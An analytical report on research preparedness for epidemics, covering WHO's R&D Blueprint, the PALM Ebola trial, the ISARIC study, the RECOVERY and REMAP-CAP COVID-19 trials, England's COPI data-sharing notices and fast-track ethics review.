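After the Ebola epidemic, WHO's member states asked it for a plan to speed up research in emergencies. WHO published the plan, called the R&D Blueprint, in 2016. It aimed to shorten the time between the declaration of an emergency and the arrival of tests, vaccines and drugs. WHO chose a short list of dangerous diseases for which few or no such products existed, and brought experts together to set research priorities, describe what a useful product would have to do, and discuss trial designs.

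In 2018 WHO added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases as a placeholder for an illness that nobody yet knew could cause an epidemic. Because researchers cannot stockpile a vaccine for an unknown disease, they can prepare by working on methods that suit many diseases, such as ways of making vaccines quickly and trial designs that do not depend on a particular product.

WHO and influenza researchers also wrote generic protocols for investigating the first cases of a new respiratory infection. One design, called First Few X, grew out of British work in 2009 on the first few hundred cases of H1N1. Each country chooses the number X according to its means. Investigators enrol the first X confirmed patients and list their close contacts. They take blood from the contacts at the start and again a few weeks later. Antibodies that appear between the two samples show who caught the infection,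 including people who never felt ill.

These studies cover a gap in ISARIC's protocol, which enrols only people in hospital. If a virus infects 1,000 people, 100 of them go to hospital and 20 of those die, the death rate will be 20% in a hospital study but 2% in a study that includes every infection. Doctors need the first figure to plan trials, and governments need the second to judge how many people an epidemic could kill. Contact studies depend even more on advance approval than hospital studies do, because they have to start very early, while investigators can still trace who infected whom.

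### The PALM trial

Researchers soon had a chance to test their planning. On 1 August 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in the east of the country. A treatment trial called PALM enrolled its first patient on 20 November, according to ContagionLive's *MAb114 and REGN-EB3 Superior to ZMapp in Ebola Clinical Trial*. That was 111 days after the declaration. In West Africa, about nine months had passed between identifying the virus and enrolling the first patient in a treatment trial.

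Mulangu, Dodd and colleagues describe the trial in *A randomized, controlled trial of Ebola Virus Disease therapeutics*. Doctors at four treatment centres gave all patients standard care and randomly assigned each to one of four experimental drugs. ZMapp, the antibody mixture from the inconclusive West African trial, served as the control. The doctors enrolled 681 patients, 673 of whom were included in the analysis.

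| Drug | What it is | Patients | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZMapp | Three antibodies | 169 | 49.7% |
| Remdesivir | Antiviral drug | 175 | 53.1% |
| mAb114 | One antibody, from an Ebola survivor | 174 | 35.1% |
| REGN-EB3 | Three antibodies | 155 | 33.5% |

The investigators added REGN-EB3 after the trial had started (Deresinski, *Treating Ebola Virus Infection*). They therefore compared it only with the 154 ZMapp patients who enrolled from then on, 51.3% of whom died. This kept any change in care or in the epidemic between the early and later months from skewing the comparison. In August 2019 the independent board monitoring the data found that mAb114 and REGN-EB3 were clearly better than the other two drugs, and the doctors stopped giving those.

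The gap of about 15 percentage points between mAb114 and ZMapp is close to the gap between ZMapp and ordinary care in the West African trial. That trial was too small to rule out chance, but each group in PALM had more than twice as many patients as the whole West African trial.

Earlier preparation helped PALM. WHO had been planning since the West African epidemic to test Ebola drugs in future outbreaks, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and all four drugs existed before this outbreak began. But PALM still took 111 days to open. In the example epidemic at the start of this report, a trial opening on day 111 would have missed more than 98% of the cases. PALM succeeded partly because the Congolese epidemic grew slowly and lasted almost two years. Only about 400 of its 3,470 cases had occurred when the trial opened, and the peak came the following April. Another outbreak, in the west of the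 country earlier in 2018, ended within 11 weeks, before a trial that took as long as PALM could have opened.

By late November 2018, doctors waiting for the trial to start had given experimental treatments to more than 160 patients under WHO's rules for emergency use outside trials. If an approved protocol had been ready in August, many of those patients could have joined the trial, and the answer might have come some weeks earlier. In October, WHO brought governments, manufacturers and researchers together to agree on how to continue the trial in later outbreaks, so that several small outbreaks could jointly supply enough patients.

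PALM settled only part of the argument about randomisation, because every patient received an experimental drug. Doctors therefore never had to ask a family to accept a chance of their relative not getting one, and the trial could not show whether ZMapp or remdesivir was better than standard care alone.

### Is a protocol for an unknown disease too general?

A plan that has to suit any disease may contain little that researchers can use, and they may write the real plan during the epidemic anyway. In 2014 the British protocol was too narrow. It was titled the "Novel Coronavirus Observational Study", and its investigators had to widen it before it could cover Ebola. The amended version is dated 25 August 2014, five months after laboratories had identified the virus in West Africa. It still listed the infections it covered (two strains of bird influenza, the coronavirus MERS, and haemorrhagic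 fevers), so a new virus might well have required another amendment.

The general parts of the protocol worked for very different illnesses. According to ISARIC, by the end of 2019 researchers had used it to start recruiting patients with MERS, bird influenza, Ebola, monkeypox and tick-borne encephalitis, an infection of the brain. The narrower entry rules were riskier because they could exclude real cases. About 4% of the first British patients in the COVID-19 study had only gut symptoms and would not have met a requirement for a respiratory symptom, though that requirement was reasonable for a respiratory virus.

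The best evidence on the case report form's usefulness comes from its COVID-19 version. *Optimising Clinical Epidemiology in Disease Outbreaks* (2024) analysed data on 950,064 patients from 42 hospital groups, networks and public health agencies. The full form had 243 fields, and these organisations used 53% of them on average. They nearly always kept the fields for whether the patient died or went home, and usually those for age, sex, other illnesses and symptoms. They often dropped the fields for laboratory tests and details of treatment, and when they kept the laboratory fields, staff filled them in for fewer than 40% of patients.

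These are the same basic questions that doctors ask about any new infection, so the form's main fault was that it asked for too much detail. The full form took about 30 minutes per patient, so a hospital admitting 40 patients a day would need 20 hours of staff time every day to complete it. Britain had research nurses in its hospitals and used 76% of the fields for more than 300,000 patients. South Africa had no dedicated research staff, so it cut the form to 21% of the fields, about 50 questions, and collected them for more than 490,000 patients.

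The analysis covers only organisations that chose to share data with ISARIC, so it leaves out any that found the form useless and wrote their own. A completed field also doesn't prove that the answer helped anyone. Some questions could not be written before the epidemic. ISARIC added fields for vaccination and virus variants more than a year after it launched the form, once there were vaccines and variants to record.

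## January to July 2020: the dormant protocols are activated

The British ISARIC investigators activated their protocol on 17 January 2020, four days after the first case outside China and two weeks before the first in Britain. Semple, Docherty and colleagues report in their slides *ISARIC and COVID-19* that activating it took one email to a deputy chief medical officer. Hospitals in England and Wales had approved the study in 2013, so they could enrol COVID-19 patients as soon as they had any.

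| Date in 2020 | Patients enrolled | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | 0 | Activation |
| 31 January | 2 | First two British cases |
| 1 March | 35 | Britain had 39 known cases |
| 1 April | 4,063 | 471 of these patients had given samples |
| 18 April | 16,749 | Cut-off for the first preprint |
| 19 April | 20,133 | Cut-off for the published paper |
| 5 June | 53,903 | End of the first wave approaching |

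At first the study included almost everyone admitted with COVID-19. By 19 April coverage had fallen to 34% of the 59,215 people admitted in England, Scotland and Wales, largely because research nurses were ill or had gone back to treating patients. That is still a large share for the worst weeks of an epidemic. It took 2,468 nurses, administrators and medical students to collect the data. Most patients were in Tier 0, which did not require consent in England and Wales.

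The investigators' software analysed the data every 30 minutes at first, and the government's scientific advisers could see the results on a secure website. Epidemic modellers also received individual patients' records. In their April preprint, the investigators linked this service to the expansion of intensive care but did not show that the decision to expand it depended on their data.

In *Features of 20 133 UK patients in hospital with covid-19*, Docherty, Harrison and colleagues (2020) reported a median age of 73 and found that 17% of patients went to intensive care or high-dependency units. Patients aged 80 or over died at about 11 times the rate of those under 50, after adjustment for sex and other illnesses. Obesity also raised the risk of death, which the early Chinese studies had not highlighted. Defining COVID-19 strictly as cough and fever would have missed 7% of the patients.

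### Missing data and unfinished follow-up

The paper's death rate was harder to interpret. When Docherty and colleagues took their data on 3 May, 26% of the patients had died, 41% had gone home and 34% were still in care. The final death rate could therefore have been anywhere from 26%, if everyone still in care survived, to 59%, if they all died. Counting only patients with a known outcome gives 39%, but that is also misleading, because patients who stay in hospital for a long time differ from those who leave or die quickly. A later analysis of 35,463 patients, with at least four weeks of follow-up, put the rate at 32%.

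Missing entries caused a larger error. The preprint reported that 47% of patients had no recorded illness besides COVID-19, but the paper, a month later, put the figure at 23%. The preprint had divided by all patients, apparently counting those with blank forms as having no other illness, while the paper left out patients with no information on the question. Some of the paper's other figures still look doubtful. Doctors recorded obesity in 11% of patients, compared with 29% of the British population, and Docherty and colleagues suspected under-reporting.

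The study included only hospital patients, so it could not show who was likely to need hospital care. The investigators also did not yet have data on the two-thirds of admitted patients they had not enrolled. They thought that staff might have preferentially enrolled the sickest patients.

### The 4C Mortality Score

The same data gave doctors a way to estimate a patient's risk of dying from information available on admission. Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) describe this 4C Mortality Score in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*. (The name comes from the Coronavirus Clinical Characterisation Consortium, which ran the study.)

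The team started with 41 measurements and dropped those missing for more than a third of patients. They filled the remaining gaps with multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value several times from the patient's other data so that the results reflect the uncertainty. Eight measurements turned out to be important. The team then fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks each measurement's weight, to avoid fitting chance patterns, and rounded the weights to whole points that a doctor could add up without a computer.

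| On admission | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | Under 50: 0; 50–59: 2; 60–69: 4; 70–79: 6; 80 or over: 7 |
| Sex | Female: 0; male: 1 |
| Other illnesses | None: 0; one: 1; two or more: 2 |
| Breaths per minute | Under 20: 0; 20–29: 1; 30 or more: 2 |
| Blood oxygen saturation | 92% or more: 0; lower: 2 |
| Consciousness | Fully alert: 0; otherwise: 2 |
| Urea (mmol/L) | Under 7: 0; 7–14: 1; over 14: 3 |
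| C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation (mg/L) | Under 50: 0; 50–99: 1; 100 or more: 2 |

For example, an alert man of 72 with diabetes might breathe 24 times a minute and have an oxygen saturation of 90%, urea of 8 and C-reactive protein of 120. He would score 14, with 6 points for age, 1 for sex, 1 for diabetes, 1 for breathing rate, 2 for oxygen saturation, 0 for alertness, 1 for urea and 2 for C-reactive protein. A woman of 45 with the same breathing rate, oxygen saturation and C-reactive protein, but normal urea and no other illness, would score 5.

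Knight and colleagues tested the score on another 22,361 patients. The death rate was 1.2% for scores of 3 or less, 9.9% for 4 to 8, 31.4% for 9 to 14, and 61.5% for 15 or more. If one patient who died and one who survived are picked at random, there is a 77% chance that the one who died had the higher score, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A machine-learning model with many more inputs reached 78%, and 15 older scores ranged from 61% to 76%. One of those older scores had reached 98% on the patients its designers used to build it, but only 73% on the British patients.

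The score was most useful for patients with the lowest and highest scores. Just over half the patients scored 9 to 14, and the death rate in that group was close to the 30% average, so a doctor often learned little from knowing a patient's group.

The test was also less independent than it sounds. Knight and colleagues say the second set of patients was recruited between 21 May and 29 June, but they excluded anyone admitted in the last four weeks of that period. That leaves 12 days of admissions, and British hospitals were by then admitting far too few people to supply 22,361 patients. Most had probably entered hospital earlier, in the same weeks as the patients used to build the score, and staff had entered their data late. All were also admitted before dexamethasone became standard treatment, so the score may overstate the risk for later patients even if it still ranks them correctly.

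### The hibernated influenza studies

The ISARIC protocol was one of several that Britain had ready. In the 2009 pandemic, the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), England's public funder of health research, commissioned studies quickly, but some finished too late to affect care. A study funded in 2008, before the pandemic, had results within weeks of the first British cases. In 2012 the NIHR therefore paid teams to set up studies for the next influenza pandemic, get permission to run them, test them where possible and then put them into hibernation.

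Keeping the dormant studies ready took work. Simpson, Beever and colleagues (2019) report in *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* that hospital administrators regularly tried to close the studies because they had no category for research that was approved but not recruiting. One team had built its study on patient-record software that family doctors were abandoning, and had to add a second system. The team behind ASAP, a trial of steroids for influenza, rehearsed activating the trial and named a deputy for each key person, including the chief investigator. In 2018 the teams were asked to adapt their studies to other new infections.

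*The UK hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine hibernated studies, including ISARIC's, and describes what had happened to them by about the start of April 2020.

| Study | Purpose | Position in spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| FluTEST | Surveys of public behaviour | First to start, almost unchanged |
| ISARIC protocol | Patients in hospital | Active since 17 January |
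| UKOSS | Pregnant women in hospital | Started, with only the disease changed |
| FLU-CATs | Helping family doctors decide whom to send to hospital | Started, adapted to telephone consultations |
| PAINTED | Sorting patients in emergency departments | Started as PRIEST, after a fast review of changes |
| RTM | Forecasting the epidemic | Already running on seasonal influenza, then adapted |
| EAVE | Linked records to test vaccines and drugs | Expanded, but awaiting ethics and privacy permissions |
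| ASAP | Steroid trial | Became part of RECOVERY |
| PIPS | Blood tests to measure spread in the population | Not activated |

Simpson and colleagues, who also ran the studies, say that eight of the nine were activated and call the portfolio an optimal way to prepare. But only five were collecting data under plans made in advance. One was already running, one was waiting for permission and one had joined a different trial. The letter gives no start dates for most of the studies, so we can't tell how much time hibernation saved.

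PIPS failed because it relied on Health Survey for England staff to visit households and take blood samples, and the survey stopped its visits when social distancing began. The designers of PIPS could not control this. The study was meant to run only during a pandemic, and the 2019 paper had already noted that it depended on the survey continuing through one.

### REMAP-CAP

After 2009, REMAP-CAP's designers took a different approach by planning a trial that would run continuously in patients with ordinary severe pneumonia and could switch to a new infection. Gordon (2024), who leads the trial in Britain, describes it in *Witness Statement of Professor Anthony Gordon*, his evidence to the UK's pandemic inquiry. Before 2020 the trial had European Union funding and was recruiting at 12 British sites.

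It is a platform trial, so investigators can add and drop treatments without starting a new trial. One core protocol applies everywhere, and appendices cover each region's rules. The treatments are grouped into "domains", such as steroids or antivirals. A patient can enter several domains at once, and a hospital can skip any it cannot run.

The trial has no fixed number of patients. At intervals, statisticians use all the data so far to calculate the probability that each treatment is better than the alternatives. The investigators report a result when that probability crosses a threshold set in advance. The trial also assigns more new patients to the treatments that look best so far. This design suits a new disease because the investigators don't have to guess the death rate beforehand, whereas the Toronto team had to guess it for SARS.

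The main outcome was the number of days, out of 21, that a patient survived without a ventilator or drugs to support the heart. Someone who needed a ventilator for three days scored 18, someone who needed one for two weeks scored 7, and anyone who died scored −1.

Even this trial needed changes. Starting on 31 January, the investigators amended the entry criteria, main outcome and analysis timetable, and they enrolled their first COVID-19 patient on 9 March. They had designed the trial for critically ill patients because, in earlier pandemics, people who became critically ill usually did so on or soon after admission. COVID-19 progressed more slowly, so in May they extended the trial to ordinary wards.

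REMAP-CAP eventually enrolled 10,297 COVID-19 patients worldwide, 5,580 of them in Britain. Its most important result was for tocilizumab and sarilumab, two drugs that dampen the immune response. Among critically ill patients, 27.3% died with these drugs and 35.8% without them, so the drugs saved about one life for every 12 people treated. Hydroxychloroquine and the antiviral combination lopinavir-ritonavir made outcomes worse. Full-dose heparin, which prevents blood clots, helped moderately ill patients but not critically ill ones. Plasma from recovered patients was unlikely to help most of the critically ill. Of the 14 treatments the trial reported on, Gordon counts five as probably beneficial, three as ineffective and six as possibly harmful.

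### RECOVERY

RECOVERY had no dormant protocol of its own. *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby* (Horby, 2024) gives the dates below. Horby, one of RECOVERY's two leaders, also chaired NERVTAG, the government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses. NERVTAG first discussed treatments on 21 January. Treatments were on the agenda again a week later, but the meeting overran. On 30 January the group heard that ASAP's lead investigator was amending his steroid trial to cover the new coronavirus. On 21 February it recommended testing unproven drugs only in trials, with central coordination.

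In February Horby also applied for money to run a platform trial in China. The funders agreed on 5 March, but by then China had its epidemic under control, and they asked him to consider moving the trial to Britain or the EU. The day before, he had met Martin Landray and Richard Peto, two Oxford trial specialists, and they had given themselves two weeks to open a trial. Landray had a draft by 6 March. The chief medical officer backed the plan on 10 March, and the first patient joined on 19 March.

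Set-up took 15 days counted from the meeting on 4 March, not the ten that Sandercock and colleagues' dates imply. That is still very fast, but the decision to run this trial came six weeks after the advisers first discussed treatments. The delay did little harm in Britain because it had so few patients before March, but it would have done far more in a country where the epidemic started earlier.

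The trial was simple for hospitals. A computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of the drugs under test, with no placebo. In the dexamethasone comparison, 2,104 patients received 6 milligrams a day for up to ten days, and 4,321 received usual care alone. The table shows the share of each group who died within 28 days, the trial's main outcome.

| Breathing support on entry | Dexamethasone | Usual care |
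|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen without a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Patients in the dexamethasone group happened to be about a year older on average. After adjustment for age, the drug cut deaths by about a third among people on ventilators and by about a fifth among others on oxygen. It did not help patients who needed no oxygen. Their death rate was higher with the drug than without it, but the difference could be due to chance.

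Detecting these differences took a large trial. With its planned 2,200 patients, ASAP would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the overall reduction in deaths, though its main outcome also counted admissions to intensive care. When RECOVERY announced its result in June, the REMAP-CAP team analysed its own data on hydrocortisone, a related steroid. It found a 93% probability of benefit, which was below the trial's threshold but useful as independent support. NHS England later estimated that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021.

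RECOVERY went on to find three more treatments that reduced deaths, including tocilizumab. Ten others, among them hydroxychloroquine and plasma, did not help.

### What RECOVERY improvised and what it inherited

The RECOVERY protocol was mostly improvised. Horby calls it "essentially a new protocol", though it took some elements from his application for the Chinese trial and drew heavily on earlier large Oxford trials. Its link to the hibernated studies is less clear. Simpson and colleagues describe the dexamethasone arm as effectively an adaptation of ASAP, and the two used the same daily dose. The public inquiry's report of April 2026, quoted on the RECOVERY website, says that a hibernated study informed the trial. But Horby does not mention ASAP as a source, and ASAP's lead investigator is one of Simpson's co-authors.

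Because of ASAP, somebody had at least already worked out how to test this drug on people with a severe viral infection. That may have mattered, because on 9 March the government's advisers ranked steroids below three other treatments. RECOVERY could test several drugs at once, so its leaders did not have to choose only the top-ranked one.

The NIHR already paid research nurses across the health service, a workforce that no team could have recruited and trained in two weeks. On 16 March, the health department told staff it funded through the NIHR to put national COVID-19 studies first. The NIHR's research network then stopped opening sites for other studies, according to *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK*.

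RECOVERY took some of its data from Britain's existing national records of hospital admissions and deaths, but its staff had to write 50 algorithms to combine more than 25 files from seven organisations. A death could appear in any of eight sources. Regulators and ethics committees reviewed the trial unusually quickly, and the funders already had a call for COVID-19 research open.

Gordon concludes that hibernated protocols "may have some benefit", but that writing a protocol and getting it approved are small parts of running a study. He would rather keep large trials running between pandemics and adapt them. He leads such a trial, so he is not neutral, but RECOVERY supports his point about protocols, because the plan was the part of the trial that Britain could most easily produce in a hurry.

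REMAP-CAP is weaker evidence for the second half of the claim. It enrolled its first COVID-19 patient only ten days before RECOVERY and did not receive national priority until 31 March. RECOVERY recruited 10,000 people in two months, nearly twice as many as REMAP-CAP has recruited in Britain altogether. The comparison is a little unfair, because REMAP-CAP concentrated on intensive care, where there are fewer patients. Still, RECOVERY's simple design and its presence in nearly every hospital mattered more than REMAP-CAP's ten-day lead.

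Existing documents seem to have helped more when there was less time. Horby reports that a trial of lopinavir-ritonavir in Wuhan enrolled its first patient on 18 January, less than three weeks after the outbreak became public. Its investigators used ISARIC's data collection tools and parts of a MERS protocol.

Britain's ISARIC study is harder to judge. Docherty and colleagues argue that nobody could develop, approve and open such a study in time once a pandemic had begun. That seems too strong, since RECOVERY took 15 days and a similar effort starting on 17 January would have finished in early February. But RECOVERY moved that fast because the whole country was alarmed by then and officials could set other research aside. In mid-January Britain had no patients, and few hospitals would have dropped other work to approve a study of a disease they had never seen.

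### Most trials were too small

Few countries concentrated their patients in this way. In *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials*, Bugin and Woodcock (2021), two officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, estimated that only about 5% of trial arms (groups of patients assigned to the same treatment) were both randomised and adequately powered. Because the figure counts arms rather than patients, a small two-arm trial affects it as much as a huge one. It is therefore a better measure of how many teams wasted their effort than of how many patients took part in useless research.

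Britain did well mainly because patients who joined a trial tended to join the same few trials. In the United States, more than 100,000 people received convalescent plasma outside a randomised trial, and doctors kept arguing about whether it worked. Britain's RECOVERY trial randomised 11,558 people and found that plasma did not reduce deaths.

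## 2020 to 2022: emergency data law and fast ethics review

Permission is often the slowest of the four parts of readiness. It has to come from several people who work under different rules, and any one of them can stop a study. A study of patients' records in England has to meet three separate requirements.

| Requirement | The question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of confidentiality | Has the patient agreed, or does a law allow doctors to share the record anyway? | The patient, or the official who holds the legal power |
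| Data protection law | Is there a lawful ground for using this personal data, and is all of it needed? | Each organisation that controls the data |
| Ethics review | Is the research worth its risks, and does it treat people fairly? | A research ethics committee |

Suppose a team wants to link family doctors' records to death certificates to learn who dies of a new infection. An ethics committee may approve the study, but doctors who hand over names and diagnoses without consent or a legal power still breach their duty of confidentiality. Even with such a power, each organisation also needs a ground under data protection law. Doctors can usually still refuse, because these rules permit them to share records but don't require it.

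### The 2002 regulations

England already had a legal gateway for epidemics, a power to share confidential data for a stated purpose without each person's consent. *The Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002* set aside the duty of confidentiality for the uses they permit.

Regulation 3 covers infectious disease and other risks to public health. Health service staff, and people who work on disease surveillance for public authorities, may use confidential information to recognise trends, control the spread of a disease, and monitor outbreaks, vaccination programmes and side effects. They don't need approval for each project. The health secretary can also order people to process information for these purposes, immediately if necessary, and can fine those who don't comply up to £5,000.

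Regulation 5 is the usual route for research, such as a study that links records from several sources. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees health research in England, must approve each project, and can do so only after an ethics committee has approved it. On either route, users must remove identifying details they don't need, limit who sees the information, and check at least once a year that they still need it.

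### The notices of March 2020

On 20 March 2020 the health department issued a general notice under regulation 3 that required family doctors, health service organisations, local authorities and the department's own agencies to share confidential information needed for a "Covid-19 purpose". Separate notices covered NHS England; NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national data systems; and UK Biobank, a long-term study of half a million volunteers.

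The purposes included finding and testing patients, tracking hospital capacity and equipment, providing services, and "research and planning in relation to Covid-19". The list was explicitly open-ended. Organisations could use the information only for these purposes and had to record what they processed.

Including research stretched the law a little, because regulation 3 does not mention it. A study qualified only if it helped with a purpose the regulation does mention, such as controlling the spread of disease. In spring 2020 it was easy to argue that almost any COVID-19 study did. By June 2022 officials thought fewer and fewer projects would qualify, according to NHS England's *Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002 (COPI) COPI Notice Exit* (2022).

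The general notice was due to expire on 30 September 2020, after six months. Ministers extended it four times, the third time in September 2021 (Mitchell, 2021, *COPI notices extended until March 2022*). It lapsed on 30 June 2022, after 27 months.

The obligation to share ended that day, but the 2002 regulations stayed in force. Researchers who still needed identifiable information had to obtain patients' consent, show that regulation 3 still covered them, or get approval under regulation 5. Otherwise they had to delete the information. In *COPI notice transition applications* (2022), the Health Research Authority asked for applications by 5 May, eight weeks before the expiry date. Applicants needed a favourable ethics opinion, a diagram of every flow of identifiable data, security assurances and a plan for telling patients.

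The HRA had published these instructions by March. NHS England's *Control of patient information (COPI) Notices* (2022), a circular about the expiry, came out on 4 May, the day before the deadline. It listed UK Biobank's COVID-19 work, a trial of breathing support and a national database of chest scans among the programmes that had relied on the notices. NHS England also asked organisations to consider keeping records that the public inquiry might want, so some organisations had reasons both to delete and to keep the same information. After June, narrower notices allowed continued use of family doctors' records through OpenSAFELY, a secure analysis platform.

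### The European public health exception

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers public health, including serious cross-border health threats, and another covers scientific research. Both depend on an EU or national law that contains safeguards, so what researchers can do varies by country.

The public health exception has no expiry date, and no minister has to activate it. But it only permits the use of data. It doesn't require hospitals to share their records, and it doesn't override national rules on medical confidentiality. In 2020, England needed the notices as well as data protection law. The notices dealt with confidentiality and made sharing compulsory, while data protection law still applied to everything organisations did under them.

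### Fast-track ethics review

Fast-track ethics review applies the usual standards within days. Britain had written its procedure before the pandemic, as described in the Health Research Authority's *Research in a public health emergency* (2020). A researcher first contacted the HRA's director of approvals, who considered whether delay would harm public health. If it would, the director called an extra meeting of a standing ethics committee or formed a new one, with the usual mix of experts and lay members. The HRA expected to do this for very few of the roughly 6,000 studies it reviewed each year, because it was expensive and relied heavily on a few key people. In the first year of the pandemic, the HRA reviewed about 700 COVID-19 studies, half of them within 36 hours, according to NHS Medicines Resources' *Fast track research approval "here to stay," says regulator*.

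Reviews can also run in parallel. If an ethics committee, a drug regulator and a hospital take 10, 20 and 30 days, applying to all three at once cuts the total wait from 60 days to 30. British researchers were told to contact the medicines regulator and the network that arranges hospital sites at the same time as the HRA, and the HRA worked with the regulator to speed up its part.

Reviewing changes to an approved study should be even quicker, because the committee has already judged the rest of the study. At WHO, two committee members can approve a minor change or an additional research centre without a full meeting. This helps dormant protocols most, because they nearly always need changes when an emergency comes.

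The table compares ordinary and emergency review times. The British figures are averages from two Health Research Authority publications, *Public involvement in a pandemic* (2021) and *Fast-track review service helps COVID-19 research deliver results quickly* (2020), whose figures differ slightly. The Dutch and Kenyan emergency figures are medians from *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* (IJkema, Janssens and colleagues, 2021) and *Pandemic preparedness and responsiveness of research review committees* (Hinga, Jeena and colleagues, 2022), respectively.

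| Country | Ordinary review | COVID-19 review |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 62 days | 5 to 7 days |
| Netherlands | 98 days | 10.5 days |
| Kenya, new studies | About four months | 83 days |
| Kenya, changes to existing studies | Not reported | 45 days |

British and Dutch ethics committees were fast partly because they had less other work. In Britain, applications for other kinds of research fell by 30%, and committee members, who are unpaid, were at home and could meet online at short notice. Dutch committees also began reviewing incomplete applications and accepted some of the paperwork later. An emergency that left ordinary research running would put more strain on the same committees.

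The Kenyan figures cover one large research programme, which submitted only ten new COVID-19 studies. The national committee aimed to give its first response within 14 days but took a median of 19. It had closed at first because of the lockdown, then had to move from paper to an online system. New rules required every study to have permits from the national research authority and the county government. French doctors' remarks about research had also caused public anger about exploitation, so officials examined each proposal more closely. Researchers added to the delay by taking a median of 24 days to answer each round of comments.

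Parallel review saves time only if the reviewers keep working on the same version of a protocol. Kenya tried joint review once, for a clinical trial, and the team sent its protocol to several bodies at the same time. The bodies did not make a joint decision and replied at different speeds, so the researchers were revising the protocol for one committee before another had commented on the original.

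Ethics review times in Africa have remained uneven since then. *Ethical approval processes for research during public health emergencies in Africa* (Fallah, Ilesanmi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approval process for a ten-country study of behaviour and mpox, a viral disease. Approval took 21 days in Congo and 76 in Rwanda, and more than nine months passed between the first application and the last approval. Some countries then required a further permit or registration.

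The same paper describes a much faster case in Uganda. In 2022, trial vaccines arrived 79 days after the country declared an Ebola outbreak. When Ebola returned in 2025, the doses and the trial protocol were already there, and a vaccine trial began three days after the declaration. A review can take hours or days if the reviewers already know the study and the drug is already in stock.

### Did faster review mean worse review?

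The Dutch evidence on fast review is mostly reassuring, but it comes from people judging their own work. Of 21 committee representatives, 19 rated their fast reviews as equal in quality to normal ones, but only 13 thought they had been as strict as usual. Leniency about paperwork may explain the difference, since eight respondents had weighed administrative matters differently and only one had weighed ethical matters differently. Committees still rejected two of 28 COVID-19 studies. No independent reviewers reread the applications to see what the committees had missed.

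In Britain, patient and public involvement in planning studies fell early in the pandemic, before applications reached an ethics committee. Normally 80% of applications describe such involvement, but only 22% of those for urgent COVID-19 studies did in March and April 2020. Half of the researchers who explained the omission blamed a lack of time. In May the Health Research Authority (HRA) set up a service that put researchers in touch with patient groups, and by August 85% of applications described involvement. The groups had been willing to help all along, and many had already moved online.

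A different weakness of WHO's Ebola reviews was that the sub-committee handling them had no lay member, as Alirol, Kuesel and colleagues (2017) report in *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies*. It still objected to consent forms full of technical language. The first decision took about six working days, but final approval took a median of 16.5, largely because protocols were internally inconsistent or incomplete. Most of these faults were unrelated to Ebola, so researchers could have fixed them in a protocol written years earlier.

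Fast review can also make it easier to open too many trials. Each Dutch committee ran its own fast track, with limited knowledge of what the others had approved. Members worried about duplicated research and about how much blood several studies were taking from the same patients. Even when a committee decides each application soundly, its approvals can add to the excess of small trials described in the previous section. By January 2022, Britain had restricted its fast track to studies of transmission, vaccines, diagnostics, and preventive or early treatments that would report within a year, according to the Health Research Authority's *Fast track review guidance for COVID-19 studies* (2022).

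### The argument for emergency powers

The case for letting a government order the sharing of medical records without consent rests on four premises:

1. Some urgent studies need confidential records that researchers can't get in time by asking patients or using the ordinary approvals.
2. The benefit of those studies outweighs the loss of privacy.
3. The power ends when the emergency does.
4. Patients will continue to trust doctors with their information.

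**Necessity.** Asking millions of people for consent during an epidemic is impractical, and those who respond will differ from those too ill to respond. The ordinary approvals may not have had to be slow. Ethics committees cut their review times from weeks to days that spring, and the HRA might have done the same for approvals under regulation 5, although those approvals would not have obliged anyone to share data.

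UK Biobank's volunteers had already agreed to let researchers use their health records, but each family doctor's practice had to approve the release of its data, according to UK Biobank's *General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR) FAQs*. Here the notice overrode the doctors' discretion but not the patients' wishes. The total time saved by the notices is unknown. NHS England credits them with giving organisations the "confidence" to share, which suggests that many could have shared lawfully without an order but were afraid to.

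The 2002 regulations limit who can see patient information and how much of it they can use, but the purposes for sharing it were open-ended. Patients' opt-outs generally did not apply, nor did their right to have data erased, as Bolton NHS Foundation Trust's *Coronavirus (COVID-19): notification to organisations to share information* told them. The HRA keeps a register of data transfers approved under regulation 5 and publishes entries from it, but the regulations require no such register for regulation 3. Counting deaths by age and illness easily justifies the intrusion on privacy. "Planning" might or might not justify it, and without a public list of uses, which would have been easy to publish, patients have little means of judging.

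The time limits did some good. Ministers had to sign a new notice for each extension, and most of the powers eventually ended. But the minister who used the power could also extend it by letter, without a vote in Parliament, and did so four times. The limits would be more credible if somebody else had to agree to each extension.

### The dispute over family doctors' records

In 2021, a scheme that was meant to be permanent tested the fourth premise. NHS Digital planned to collect records automatically from every family doctor's practice in England, beginning on 1 July. It would pseudonymise the records, replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes, and make them available for planning and research. Patients had until 23 June to opt out. Companies as well as universities could apply for the data, and NHS Digital could reverse the coding in some circumstances.

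The privacy campaign medConfidential, in *Collecting GP data* (2021), objected that patients who opted out after the uploads began could stop new data from leaving the practice but could not get the old data deleted. One opt-out kept a patient's record in the practice. The other, the national opt-out, restricted what NHS Digital could pass on in identifiable form but did not stop it from collecting the record. Many people had heard of neither opt-out. Which?'s *NHS patient data sharing* (2021) found that 40% of those who did not know about the scheme wanted to opt out once they learned of it.

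Doctors were uneasy too. In *GPDPR versus GDPR*, Shemtob (2021) accepted that the emergency had justified more data sharing, but doubted that the same amount could become the default afterwards unless each patient was told directly.

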